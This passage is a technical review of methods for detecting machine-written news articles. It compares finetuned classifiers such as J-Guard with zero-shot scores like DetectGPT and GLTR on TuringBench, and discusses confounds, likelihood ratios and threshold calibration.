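The gains are smallest for PPLM and GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the detector on GPT-2's output, and PPLM is GPT-2 with a steering mechanism added, so the detector already did well on both and had less room to improve. But finetuning removed about as large a share of the mistakes for GPT-2 as for the other generators, except PPLM. The unchanged detector ranked 14.3% of GPT-2 pairs wrongly and the finetuned one 2.0%, a reduction of 86%. The reduction was 90% for Grover, which has the largest gain in the table, and only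 59% for PPLM.

The finetuned detector did worst on articles from ChatGPT, the newest of the six generators, where it still ranked 7.5% of the pairs wrongly.

Each GLTR figure in the table is an average of four scores that often differ widely. *ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same group that uses the same sources of articles, reports the four separately. On GPT-3's articles, the entropy score had an AUROC of 0.756 and the other three had between 0.34 and 0.36, so the average of all four was 0.454. On CTRL's articles, the best score was log-rank at 0.956, almost as good as the finetuned OpenAI detector, while entropy reached only 0.379.

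#### Disagreement about the starting point

The explanation for GPT-2's small gain is plausible, but it depends on the detector scoring high before finetuning, and other researchers got much lower scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the OpenAI detector on TuringBench's GPT-2 articles and got an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing, while the *J-Guard* paper reports 0.857. On CTRL's articles they got 0.366, compared with 0.763 in *J-Guard*. The GPT-2 result surprised them because OpenAI had trained the detector on that model's output.

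Uchendu and colleagues had found much the same two years earlier. The unchanged detector had an F1 of 0.42 on the articles from the largest GPT-2. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are machine-written) with recall (the share of machine-written articles that are flagged). They used the larger version of the detector, as Kumarage and colleagues did, so its size can't account for the difference. But they cut their test articles in half to make the task harder, which may explain part of it. The *J-Guard* group doesn't explain in either of its two papers why its own figures differ.

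The scores after finetuning agree much more closely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with a plain RoBERTa, which had not been trained on GPT-2's output, and finetuned it on each generator in turn. Its AUROC was between 0.988 and 1.0 on all six generators, four of which are also in the table above. A detector therefore doesn't need OpenAI's earlier training to score highly on these articles. If the lower starting figures are right, the gain from finetuning is larger than the table suggests.

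The same experiment shows how AUROC can make a detector look better than its yes-or-no verdicts are. On GPT-3's articles, the finetuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.988 but an F1 of only 0.72. It ranked nearly every machine article above nearly every human one, but the threshold for its verdicts was in the wrong place.

#### The same generator in another dataset

The published version of the *J-Guard* paper has a second set of Grover articles, from a collection called NeuralNews whose human articles come from the New York Times. On this set, finetuning raised the OpenAI detector's AUROC from 0.962 to 0.993, a gain of 0.031. On TuringBench's Grover articles, Kumarage and colleagues measured a gain of 0.229, from 0.746 to 0.975. DetectGPT's score on Grover also rose, from 0.549 to 0.815.

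How much finetuning helps depends on the whole collection of articles, including the human-written ones, at least as much as on which generator was used. An editor therefore can't use the table's Grover results to tell how much finetuning would help on the articles they need to check.

### What a simple classifier achieves with the same labels

Kumarage and colleagues also trained some much simpler classifiers on the news articles. One of them, a logistic regression on a "bag of words", uses only how often each word occurs in an article and ignores word order. It averaged 0.80 over the six generators, the same as the unchanged OpenAI detector. It scored higher than that detector on Grover, CTRL, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and lower on PPLM and GPT-2.

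This result shows how valuable labels can be. OpenAI's detector is a large neural network trained on far more documents, but not on labelled news. A list of word weights, trained on roughly 12,000 news articles by the generator being detected, did as well. When the researchers replaced the word counts with word vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses), the average rose to 0.84.

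The finetuned detector needed both the labels and a network that can process words in context to reach 0.96. The simple classifiers had the same labels but scored lower.

#### Could the detectors simply measure length?

Part of the high scores may have nothing to do with style. Uchendu and colleagues report the average length of the articles in TuringBench, and it differs greatly by author:

| Author | Words per article (average ± standard deviation) | Sentences per article (average) |
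|---|---|---|
| Human | 233 ± 42 | 15.0 |
| Grover (largest) | 279 ± 98 | 9.2 |
| CTRL | 398 ± 65 | 20.0 |
| PPLM (with GPT-2) | 189 ± 52 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 118 ± 63 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 | 130 ± 55 | 5.0 |

By a rough calculation, a detector that used only article length would have an AUROC of about 0.93 on GPT-3 articles, compared with 0.951 for the finetuned OpenAI detector. The average human article is 103 words longer than the average GPT-3 article. If lengths follow a bell curve, the difference between a random human article and a random GPT-3 article has a standard deviation of √(42² + 55²), or about 69 words, so the human article is longer in about 93% of pairs. The same calculation gives 0.93 for GPT-2 and 0.98 for CTRL, where the machine articles are longer.

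A detector needs labels to use article length as a clue, because short articles are more likely to be machine-written when the generator is GPT-3, and long ones when it is CTRL. Finetuning separately for each generator provides those labels.

Uchendu and colleagues' results with finetuned BERT fit this suspicion. They trained on full articles but tested on half-articles, so a human article in the test had about 116 words, the length of a complete GPT-2 article. BERT's F1 was below 0.80 for all six generators whose articles averaged under 130 words, and above 0.88 for the other thirteen. BERT may have learned to label short articles as machine-written and then mislabeled the shortened human ones. Short texts may also just be harder to classify, or these six generators may have written better.

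Length can't fully explain the finetuned detector's scores. By the same calculation, an article's word count alone would give only about 0.67 for Grover and 0.74 for PPLM, but the detector scored above 0.96 on both. These two results are the best evidence in TuringBench that finetuning taught the detector something about the writing. The bag-of-words classifier's score of only 0.806 on GPT-3 is also evidence against the length explanation, because its input includes the article's length unless the researchers rescaled the counts of individual words.

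Later work also suggests that TuringBench is easy for any detector trained on it. In *DeTeCtive*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa classifier on articles from all 19 generators together. It reached an average recall of 99.6%, which is the mean of its accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts. Binoculars, which had no training on the articles, reached 51.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Guo and colleagues describe the dataset as comparatively easy.

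The gap between finetuned and zero-shot detectors is much narrower on newer text. In a test from *OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark of text from more recent open models, a simple zero-shot log-probability score caught 99.9% of the machine texts, and 84% of the texts it flagged were machine-written. TuringBench's generators date from 2020 or earlier, so its results probably overstate the advantage of training over zero-shot detection on current models.

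### J-Guard: adding the habits of a newsroom

Kumarage and colleagues, a team that included journalists, designed J-Guard on the theory that generators imitate a newsroom's house style imperfectly. A program reads each article and computes 14 numbers that describe its style. They fall into three groups:

- Structure and grammar: the average number of words per sentence, the average number of sentences per paragraph, the length of the first sentence and of the first paragraph, and the average number of passive sentences and of past-tense sentences per paragraph.
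- Punctuation: the number of exclamation marks, number signs, apostrophes and Oxford commas per paragraph.
- Formatting: the number of dates, times and numbers that break the rules of the Associated Press Stylebook, such as "Monday" shortened to "Mon." or "a.m." written without periods.

That makes only 13. The fourteenth appears to be another apostrophe count, which shows up under its own name in the paper's charts.

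A logistic regression on the 14 numbers alone had an average AUROC of 0.89. It beat the unchanged OpenAI detector on every generator except PPLM, and it beat a classifier using thousands of word counts on all six generators.

J-Guard combines the 14 numbers with a RoBERTa classifier, which summarises an article as 768 numbers. Because the 14 could easily have little effect beside the 768, the researchers rescale them so that their squares add up to 1, attach them to the 768 and rescale the whole list. A small network, the "guidance head", expands these 782 numbers to 1,024 and compresses them to 256. A last set of layers reduces the 256 to two outputs, for "human" and "machine". The researchers train all the parts together with the same cross-entropy loss.

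The rescaling divides all 14 features by the same number, so their relative sizes do not change. A first paragraph of 60 words still enters the network as a value 300 times as large as an average of 0.2 Oxford commas, and the later layers have to learn to correct for this difference.

| Generator | Word counts | 14 features alone | J-Guard | J-Guard's lead over the finetuned OpenAI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
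| Grover | 0.816 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.011 |
| CTRL | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.972 | 0.003 |
| PPLM | 0.792 | 0.873 | 0.965 | −0.001 |
| GPT-2 | 0.822 | 0.931 | 0.975 | −0.005 |
| GPT-3 | 0.806 | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.017 |
| ChatGPT | 0.810 | 0.883 | 0.934 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.804 | 0.888 | 0.967 | 0.006 |

J-Guard's lead is much smaller than the 0.159 gain from finetuning. The ChatGPT test has about 1,800 human and 1,800 machine articles, so an AUROC near 0.93 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.01, about the size of J-Guard's lead on that test. The margin on the difference between the two detectors is probably somewhat smaller, because both scored the same articles. Kumarage and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

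Besides the 14 features, the two detectors differ in size and prior training. J-Guard starts from the smaller version of RoBERTa. The OpenAI detector is the large version and had already trained on GPT-2, and the researchers suggest this is why it beat J-Guard on GPT-2 and PPLM. The same paper makes a cleaner comparison by training four base models (RoBERTa, BERT, DeBERTa and DistilBERT) with and without the features. All four had a higher average AUROC with them.

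#### Do the features measure journalism?

The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each feature contributed to the logistic regression's predictions. The length of the first paragraph mattered most for CTRL, GPT-2 and ChatGPT, the number of sentences per paragraph for GPT-3, and the number of words per sentence for Grover. The Stylebook's formatting rules mattered little. Violations of the number rule contributed at most 0.04, compared with up to 0.27 for the length of the first paragraph. Dates and times belong to a group of five minor features whose combined contribution rounds to zero for every generator.

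So the 14 numbers mainly describe the shape of an article. This shape may be a sign of journalism, because reporters write short paragraphs and short openings, but it may also reflect how the dataset's makers saved the text. The program finds paragraphs by line breaks, so if a generator produced none, the whole article would count as its first paragraph. The paper's chart of introduction lengths runs to 300 words, longer than the average human article in TuringBench, which suggests this may have happened to some articles.

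Past tense is common in news writing because most reports describe things that have already happened. Kumarage and colleagues are therefore wrong about past tense when they explain the grammar features by saying that it and passive voice are uncommon in news. Even so, the past-tense feature was the second most important for PPLM's articles and the third for GPT-3's.

The way the program counts may explain why the past-tense feature works anyway. It treats a sentence as past tense if it contains either a past-tense verb ("voted") or a past participle, so "The bridge is closed by snow" counts too. The score is the number of such sentences per paragraph, not their share of all sentences. If a reporter writes ten one-sentence paragraphs, all in the past tense, the score is 1. If ChatGPT writes four paragraphs of three sentences each, with two in the past tense, the score is 2, even though the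 reporter used the past tense more consistently. If this explanation is right, the feature is another measure of paragraph length. The SHAP charts don't show whether it is right, because they give the average size of each feature's effect but not its direction.

The number rule has a similar flaw. As the paper describes it, writers should spell out zero to nine and use numerals from 10 up. But the Stylebook makes exceptions, including for ages and percentages, so a correctly styled "5-year-old" would count as a violation. These flaws don't undermine J-Guard's scores, but they weaken the claim that the scores come from knowledge of professional standards.

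### When someone has altered the article

J-Guard's main advantage is on text that somebody has tampered with. Kumarage and colleagues tested the detectors on articles they had paraphrased automatically and, separately, on articles with individual characters altered. The table gives the average drop in AUROC across the six generators.

| Detector | Loss on paraphrased articles | Loss on articles with altered characters |
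|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DetectGPT | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI detector, unchanged | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI detector, finetuned | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| J-Guard | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The researchers report that paraphrasing lowered scores by an average of nearly 15% for the finetuned detector and 7% for J-Guard. On ChatGPT's articles, the finetuned detector fell from 0.925 to 0.759, almost exactly the unchanged detector's score on the original articles, so the whole gain from finetuning was lost. The unchanged detector fell to 0.533, close to guessing, and J-Guard fell to 0.843.

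GLTR's scores fell little after the paraphrasing, but Kumarage and colleagues dismiss this as meaningless because GLTR was already close to guessing. That is fair for GPT-3 and Grover, but less so for ChatGPT, where GLTR scored 0.728 before the paraphrasing and still scored 0.633 after it.

The researchers credit the 14 features for J-Guard's resilience, which makes sense because changing words or characters mostly preserves the number of sentences in a paragraph and the length of the opening. But they report no test of J-Guard's own RoBERTa model without the features on altered articles. They compare J-Guard only with the finetuned OpenAI detector, which also differs in size and earlier training, so some of the resilience could come from those differences.

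### What the tests held fixed

The table gives scores before and after finetuning only for the OpenAI detector. The researchers did not test GLTR or DetectGPT with labelled articles, which could have been used, for instance, to choose GLTR's best score for each generator. The table therefore compares two methods that used no labelled articles with one that used thousands, and it doesn't show how much GLTR or DetectGPT would have improved with them.

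Each finetuned detector was also tested only on articles from the generator it was trained on. Kumarage and colleagues say they don't claim their method carries over to other generators, and that covering a new one would require a training set of its articles. We can't tell from their results how well a detector trained on GPT-3 articles would detect articles by ChatGPT.

All the ChatGPT articles used for training came from one prompt. In the published version, Kumarage and colleagues tested 1,000 further articles written with a second prompt, which told ChatGPT to act as a journalist and follow the AP style guide. The AUROC of the 14 features alone fell from 0.883 to 0.847, a bigger drop than for the word counts, so ChatGPT evidently did move closer to newspaper style. The finetuned OpenAI detector fell only from 0.925 to 0.911 and J-Guard from 0.934 to 0.917, while the unchanged OpenAI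 detector fell from 0.756 to 0.718. Finetuning therefore still helped after one change of prompt. But both prompts asked for a whole article from a headline, and someone who uses ChatGPT on a real story is more likely to give it notes, quotes or a draft.

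## Why do the untuned detectors do so badly on these articles?

Mitchell and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for DetectGPT on news articles by GPT-NeoX. Kumarage and colleagues ran the same method on news and got 0.505 for GPT-2's articles and 0.557 for GPT-3's, barely better than guessing.

Better generators don't explain the low scores, because the scores did not fall steadily as the generators got newer. GPT-NeoX came out three years after GPT-2, and ChatGPT, the newest generator in the study, was the second easiest to detect for both zero-shot methods. DetectGPT scored 0.766 and GLTR 0.728 on ChatGPT's articles, and both did far worse on GPT-2's.

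As Bao and colleagues suspected, the way companies train chatbots may even make them easier to detect. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta: the original, one finetuned on example answers, and one trained further with rewards for answers people prefer. On general instructions, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.80 to 0.91, and the models' wording became more repetitive. But each comparison used only 100 machine texts and 100 human ones, the human texts were answers to biomedical questions, and the later versions wrote much longer answers, which are easier to detect. On questions from Stack Exchange, where many answers contain code, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84. So this training may help explain the results on ChatGPT's articles, but it can't explain why GPT-2's are so hard to detect.

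Another research group also got poor results. Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023), in *GPT-who*, ran DetectGPT on TuringBench using its developers' published code and got an F1 of 0.51 on articles by the largest GPT-2 and 0.52 on articles by GPT-3. With equal numbers of human and machine articles, guessing at random gives an F1 of about 0.5, and flagging every article as machine-written gives 0.67. F1 depends on the detection threshold, so a badly chosen threshold may explain part of these low scores. The same code reached an F1 of 0.92 on another collection when each test covered one kind of text and one family of generators.

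### The scoring model is not the generator

DetectGPT's 0.95 came from a test in which GPT-NeoX both wrote and scored the articles. Kumarage and colleagues used a substitute scoring model, which they don't name, for every generator. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) points out that scoring models are often fairly small, so zero-shot methods do poorly on text unlike anything the scoring model would write.

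Using a substitute model lowers scores, but not by enough to explain these results. In Bao and colleagues' tests, DetectGPT's score fell by only 0.07 when a substitute scored GPT-NeoX's news, and it still reached 0.85 on GPT-3's. Kumarage and colleagues also used a substitute on GPT-3's news and got 0.557, so something else must explain the difference of almost 0.3.

*GPT-who* comes close to testing this directly. Its program runs GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, over an article and records each token's surprise, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. In one version, a logistic regression trained on labelled articles sees only four numbers: the average surprise, its variance, and two measures of how much it jumps from one token to the next. On articles that GPT-2 XL itself wrote, this version had an F1 of only 0.61. It did better on GPT-3's articles (0.69) and CTRL's (0.83), which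 came from other models. Even with the generator as the scoring model and with labels, averages over a whole article separated GPT-2's text from human text poorly. (The match wasn't perfect, since GPT-2 had a headline as its prompt and the detector didn't.)

Venkatraman and colleagues raised the F1 on GPT-2 XL's articles to 0.89 by adding the surprise of every token in two 20-token passages, those where surprise was most and least even. Particular passages may therefore contain useful evidence that averaging over the whole article hides. But longer articles have more passages and so tend to contain more extreme ones. Human articles in TuringBench are about twice as long as GPT-2's, so the added values may partly measure length.

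### How the generator picked its tokens

A mismatched scoring model does more harm when the generator chooses its tokens freely. Let *g* be the probability that the generator picks a token and *s* the probability that the scoring model gives it. The average surprise of the generator's text is

−Σ *g* log *s* = −Σ *g* log *g* + Σ *g* log(*g*/*s*)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the generator's distribution. A low temperature reduces this entropy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

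In the council example, the generator gave "Tuesday", "Monday", "Thursday" and "whether" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a smaller scoring model gives them 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, because few sentences in its training data continue with "whether".

| Generator's temperature | Average surprise, scored by the generator | Average surprise, scored by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
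| 1 (probabilities unchanged) | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

If reporters' words have an average score of 1.4 under the smaller model, an article generated at temperature 1 looks more human than one written by a reporter. At temperature 0.5, the generator rarely picks tokens on which the two models disagree, so its article looks machine-written under either model.

The results on TuringBench are similar. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested GLTR's scores on GPT-3's articles, all except entropy fell well below 0.5, so GPT-3's wording was usually less predictable than the reporters'. Uchendu and colleagues turned GLTR into a detector that labels an article human-written if at least 10% of its words fall outside the scoring model's top 1,000 predictions. Its F1 was 0.88 on CTRL's articles but 0.35 on GPT-3's, because it labeled most of GPT-3's articles human-written. Kumarage and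 colleagues generated their ChatGPT articles at a temperature of 0.5, which should make them easy to detect.

Temperature alone can have a large effect on detection. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) raised a generator's temperature, and 86 of 100 texts that a detector had previously caught passed as human. That detector was a finetuned classifier, but the same change in the text also makes probability scores misleading.

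Sampling is a likely cause of the low scores, but nobody has isolated its effect on TuringBench. Uchendu and colleagues list the code they used for each generator but not its sampling settings. Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two differ in training as well as temperature.

### Short articles and a rough clean-up

Kumarage and colleagues don't specify whether they used TuringBench's halved test articles. If they did, the average GPT-2 article had only about 59 words. Short texts are harder for zero-shot detectors because the gap between human and machine scores, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving every article would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.88, and cutting it to a quarter would lower it to 0.79. Length alone therefore can't explain DetectGPT's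 score of 0.505. DetectGPT also scored only 0.549 on Grover's articles, which are longer on average than the human ones.

TuringBench's clean-up also changed the text, because each deleted word leaves a break where two words meet that the author never put together. If a break lowers a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001, the article's log-probability falls by 6.9. But T5 replaces only 15% of the words, so about 85% of DetectGPT's rewrites contain the same break, and the gap between the article and its rewrites shrinks by roughly 1. The gap in the earlier example was 9, so an article would need several breaks for the damage to matter. Deleting "CNN" from every article may help a detector, because it makes CNN's own stories less predictable.

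None of these effects looks large enough alone to explain the poor results, but the choice of collection clearly matters. DetectGPT did far better on Grover's articles in the NeuralNews collection than on those in TuringBench. Both results involve the same research group and the same generator, though perhaps with different settings. This is the best evidence that much of the failure comes from TuringBench itself, but it doesn't show whether the human articles, the sampling or the clean-up is responsible. Kumarage and colleagues also warn that they may have cleaned their ChatGPT articles differently from TuringBench's, which makes comparisons between ChatGPT and the older generators less reliable.

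### Is news simply too predictable?

Edited news follows conventions, so a scoring model may predict it well and give it a machine-like score. Smirnov compared pairs of human-written texts, one formal and one informal, and counted how often each score rated the formal one as more machine-like. This happened in 91% of pairs for log-rank, 87% for a GLTR score based on top-ranked words, and 68% for average log-probability. The figure was 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT, so neither has this bias against formal writing.

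Predictable human prose probably lowers GLTR's scores somewhat, but it can't explain the pattern in the 2023 results. TuringBench uses essentially the same human articles for every generator, yet DetectGPT scored 0.806 against CTRL and 0.505 against GPT-2, so the difference must come from the machine articles. Mitchell and colleagues also tested on news and got high scores. Current chatbots are even more predictable. When Smirnov compared texts of equal length, 87% to 98% of the output from commercial models of 2025 was more predictable than the median piece of professional journalism.

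### Choices that may have lowered the 2023 scores

DetectGPT depends on convincing rewrites, and its makers found that larger versions of T5 worked better. They used T5-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, for almost all their tests, and T5-11B for GPT-NeoX and GPT-3. Kumarage and colleagues used T5-base, which has about 220 million. The smaller model probably lowered DetectGPT's accuracy, but it can't be the main reason DetectGPT scored 0.505 on GPT-2's articles, because with the same T5-base it scored 0.806 on CTRL's and 0.766 on ChatGPT's.

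GLTR's figures have a different problem, because each is an average of four scores. In the *OpenTuringBench* test on generators absent from the training data, log-rank had an F1 of 0.92, log-probability 0.91, rank 0.74 and entropy 0.68. The average, 0.81, understates the first two and overstates the last two. The entropy score caught 99.9% of machine texts by flagging nearly everything, so only 52% of the texts it flagged were machine-written. Kumarage and colleagues also left out the colour bands, which had given Gehrmann and colleagues their best result.

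There may also be a sign error in the average. Kumarage and colleagues write that they treated low entropy as the mark of a machine. But in the figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who belong to the same group, entropy did badly on CTRL's very predictable articles and well on GPT-3's less predictable ones. Predictable words usually come where the scoring model is confident and entropy is therefore low, so entropy should have done better on CTRL's articles than on GPT-3's. The results make more sense if the group counted high entropy as the mark of a machine, as Mitchell and colleagues did.

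If so, correcting the sign would lower GLTR's average on GPT-3 from 0.454 to about 0.33. GLTR would then be consistently wrong about GPT-3's articles rather than performing at chance.

### What the best possible test would compute

A detector would ideally know how common a given article is among machine-written articles and how common it is among human ones. The best score is the ratio of the two:

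Λ(*x*) = *p*(*x* | machine) / *p*(*x* | human)

Flagging an article *x* adds *p*(*x* | machine) to the true positive rate and *p*(*x* | human) to the false positive rate. An editor with a limit on false flags should therefore flag the articles with the highest ratio of *p*(*x* | machine) to *p*(*x* | human). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more machine text at the same false positive rate.

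Suppose that all news articles fall into three types:

| Type of article | Share of machine articles | Share of human articles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report in house style | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Smooth explainer | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Report full of quotes and odd details | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

Routine reports are the most predictable, so a detector that scores predictability flags them first. Flagging only these catches 50% of the machine articles and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones. A detector that uses the ratio flags explainers first, which catches 40% of the machine articles and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. Over all thresholds, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.725, and predictability has an AUROC of 0.575 if explainers are the next most predictable type.

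Smirnov argues that a score such as average log-probability is a degenerate version of the ratio. It approximates the numerator by using the scoring model in place of the generator, and it omits the denominator. The score therefore can't distinguish an article that is predictable because a machine wrote it from one that is predictable because all council reports sound alike.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars partly make up for the missing term by correcting for how predictable the context is. When Smirnov gradually changed a score from plain likelihood to this corrected form, the excess false flags on formal human writing shrank to zero. But the correction still comes from a language model rather than from reporters' writing, and Guo and colleagues found that Binoculars performed close to chance on TuringBench.

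*Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) describes OpenAI's zero-shot baseline from 2019, which flagged a text if its total log-probability was closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human ones. If the two groups' log-probabilities follow bell curves of equal width, this is the same as checking whether the ratio, calculated from that one number, is above 1. Finding the two averages requires samples of both kinds of text, so the baseline isn't entirely free of labels.

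### What a classifier learns from labels

A classifier trained on labelled articles can estimate the ratio without modelling either kind of writing separately. Write *M* for *p*(*x* | machine), *H* for *p*(*x* | human) and *c* for the probability that the classifier gives to "machine" for article *x*. With equal numbers of machine and human articles, the contribution of *x* to the average cross-entropy loss is

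−½ [*M* log *c* + *H* log(1 − *c*)]

The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to *c* is zero:

*M*/*c* = *H*/(1 − *c*), so *c* = *M*/(*M* + *H*) and *c*/(1 − *c*) = *M*/*H* = Λ(*x*)

A classifier that minimises this loss therefore gives odds equal to the ratio. For the smooth explainers in the example, *c* is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, and the odds are 4 to 1. In the OpenAI detector, the "machine" output minus the "human" output is the logarithm of these odds. If the outputs are 2 and −1, the difference is 3, so the detector estimates that such a text is *e*³, or about 20, times as common among machine texts as among human ones.

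If the training set has unequal numbers of human and AI articles, the odds are the ratio multiplied by a constant. TuringBench has 8,854 human articles and 8,164 by GPT-3, so the odds are about 8% too low. That shifts the best threshold slightly but doesn't change the ranking of the articles or the AUROC.

The derivation assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the ratio and has enough data to learn it. Twelve thousand articles are only enough to approximate it. Still, estimating the ratio is much easier than estimating how probable an article is, because anything equally common in human and machine articles cancels out. For example, the classifier doesn't have to model how often council meetings fall on a Tuesday, since that is the same in both.

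This explains why training on labeled articles helps so much on TuringBench. GLTR and DetectGPT lack the denominator of the ratio, and the human articles in the training set supply it. The machine articles come from the generator itself, with its real sampling settings, so the detector doesn't rely on a substitute scoring model that could mislead it. If GPT-3's wording is less predictable than a reporter's, the classifier can learn to count unpredictable wording as a sign of GPT-3, whereas GLTR always counts predictable wording as a sign of machine text. A simple list of word weights could match the unchanged OpenAI detector for the same reason.

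### Why the ratio belongs to its training articles

The classifier learns the ratio for the two collections in its training set, which are narrower than machine and human writing in general. In TuringBench, the human articles are mostly political stories from a handful of sources, and the machine articles come from one generator, with one set of prompts and settings, after the clean-up. Any difference between the collections affects the ratio, including differences in article length and the marks left by deleted words.

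A new generator changes the top of the ratio, and a new newspaper changes the bottom. In the example above, suppose a new generator writes 50% routine reports, 10% explainers and 40% reports full of quotes, the same mix as the human reporters. A classifier trained on the old generator still flags explainers first, and its AUROC drops from 0.725 to 0.5. If instead the generator stays the same but the editor checks a newspaper that publishes 40% explainers, the same detector wrongly flags 40% of genuine articles when it flags explainers, up from 10%.

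Before Kumarage and colleagues finetuned it, the OpenAI detector had learned the ratio for GPT-2's output against web pages, and neither half of that ratio was right for ChatGPT's articles against CNN's. A zero-shot detector depends on its scoring model in a similar way, but it isn't trained on a particular generator's output. Fu and colleagues describe both weaknesses, and Smirnov's experiments suggest that the gains from finetuning mostly don't carry over to new generators.

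## Can the zero-shot scores themselves be finetuned?

GLTR and DetectGPT have no classifier to train, but developers can still use labelled text to set the threshold, train a small classifier on the scoring model's outputs, or finetune the scoring model itself. The labels have the least influence on the threshold and the most on the scoring model.

### Setting the threshold

Calibrating a threshold requires only human-written articles. An editor can score 1,000 of them, set the threshold at the score that 10 of them exceed, and flag any new article above it. This gives a false positive rate of about 1% on similar writing. A newspaper can use its own articles from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

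Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, did this for Kazakh, using human texts that predate ChatGPT, including stories from 27 news outlets. Eight combinations of a zero-shot score and a scoring model had false positive rates of 0.6% to 1.4% on new human texts. The best, Binoculars with a small Gemma 4 model from Google, caught 50.3% of the texts from the study's four main generators. The other seven caught 1.3% to 16.5%.

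A threshold therefore limits false alarms but doesn't change the ranking of the articles, so GLTR's AUROC on GPT-3's articles would stay at 0.454.

A calibrated threshold is also reliable only for texts similar to those used to set it. The Binoculars threshold flagged 0.8% of full-length human texts but 3.0% of those that Ozaman had cut to 50 words. The number of texts used to set the threshold matters too. By Ozaman's calculation, a threshold set on 391 human texts and meant to flag 1% of human texts can flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

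Finetuned classifiers also need calibration. One that Ozaman trained on Kazakh text had an AUROC of 0.998 but wrongly flagged 7.9% of human-written news articles at its default threshold of 0.5.

### Fitting a small classifier over the scores

The simplest classifier uses a single score. Fu and colleagues score a set of reference texts of known authorship, find those whose scores are closest to the new article's, and take the share that is machine-written as the probability that the article is too. If 8 of the 10 nearest texts are machine-written, the probability is 0.8. When the reference set has equal numbers of human and machine texts, the ratio of machine to human texts among the nearest, here 8/2, or 4, estimates Λ. The method can also correct for a score that tends to be higher for human texts, because if most of the high-scoring reference texts are human, a high score will count as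 evidence of a human writer.

Gehrmann and colleagues' regression on GLTR's colour bands and the four-number version of *GPT-who* are classifiers of the same kind with a few more inputs. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) instead passes each token's log-probability through a curve *w*, learned from labelled text, before the Fast-DetectGPT calculation. If *w* is a straight line, the result is Fast-DetectGPT. If *w* flattens at low log-probabilities, it limits the weight of a single improbable surname, much as the logarithm does in log-rank. Fitting the curve only requires solving a set of linear equations.

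*AdaDetectGPT* also supplies a formula for the threshold, which limits the share of machine texts the detector misses but not the share of human texts it flags. According to *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), neither Fast-DetectGPT nor *AdaDetectGPT* controls false positives, and a curve over one variable is too simple to improve accuracy much.

*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) reports larger gains from adding a trained correction to existing zero-shot scores. The correction, trained on labelled text from one generator, GPT4All, raised DetectGPT's average AUROC on five other generators from 0.82 to 0.89.

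Ghostbuster, a 2024 detector, takes probabilities from several weak language models, searches for the most informative combinations of them and trains a classifier on those. *HLPD* (Dai, Jiang and Deng, 2025) tested it on XSum news stories that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had rewritten. Ghostbuster's AUROC was 0.935 on the GPT-3.5 rewrites and 0.930 on the GPT-4o rewrites, compared with 0.268 and 0.396 for Fast-DetectGPT. So a classifier trained on ordinary probabilities can detect rewritten news well without any change to the models that produce them.

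The inputs can also be features other than probabilities. Ozaman's logistic regression on 23 surface statistics, such as punctuation rates and the spread of sentence lengths, caught 78.8% of the machine texts, more than any zero-shot score, though with a false positive rate of 2.2%. Part of that success comes from the data, since the human texts were extracts from longer pages and the machine texts were complete compositions.

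### FIBER: one score plus thirteen verdicts

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, leave the Fast-DetectGPT score as it is and add evidence from 13 other detectors, among them DetectGPT, Binoculars and three RoBERTa classifiers. Each of the 13 contributes only a yes-or-no verdict. For a Fast-DetectGPT score *s* and a pattern of verdicts *D*,

log-odds of "machine" = log(prior odds) + log[*g*₁(*s*)/*g*₀(*s*)] + log[*h*₁(*D*)/*h*₀(*D*)]

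The prior odds come from the proportions of machine and human texts in the labelled data. *g*₁ and *g*₀ are bell curves fitted to the scores of past machine and human texts, and *h*₁ and *h*₀ measure how common the verdict pattern is in each group. If the prior odds are even, the score is three times as common among machine texts as among human texts, and the verdict pattern is half as common, then the odds that the text is machine-written are 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6.

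To estimate *h*, Li and colleagues borrow item response theory from educational testing. It infers students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the detectors are the students and the texts are the questions. A new article's difficulty is unknown, so the program averages over the difficulties of past texts.

Adding the two log ratios assumes that the score and the verdicts are independent once we know who wrote the text. This is only roughly true, because all 14 detectors process the same words, but Li and colleagues accept it as an approximation.

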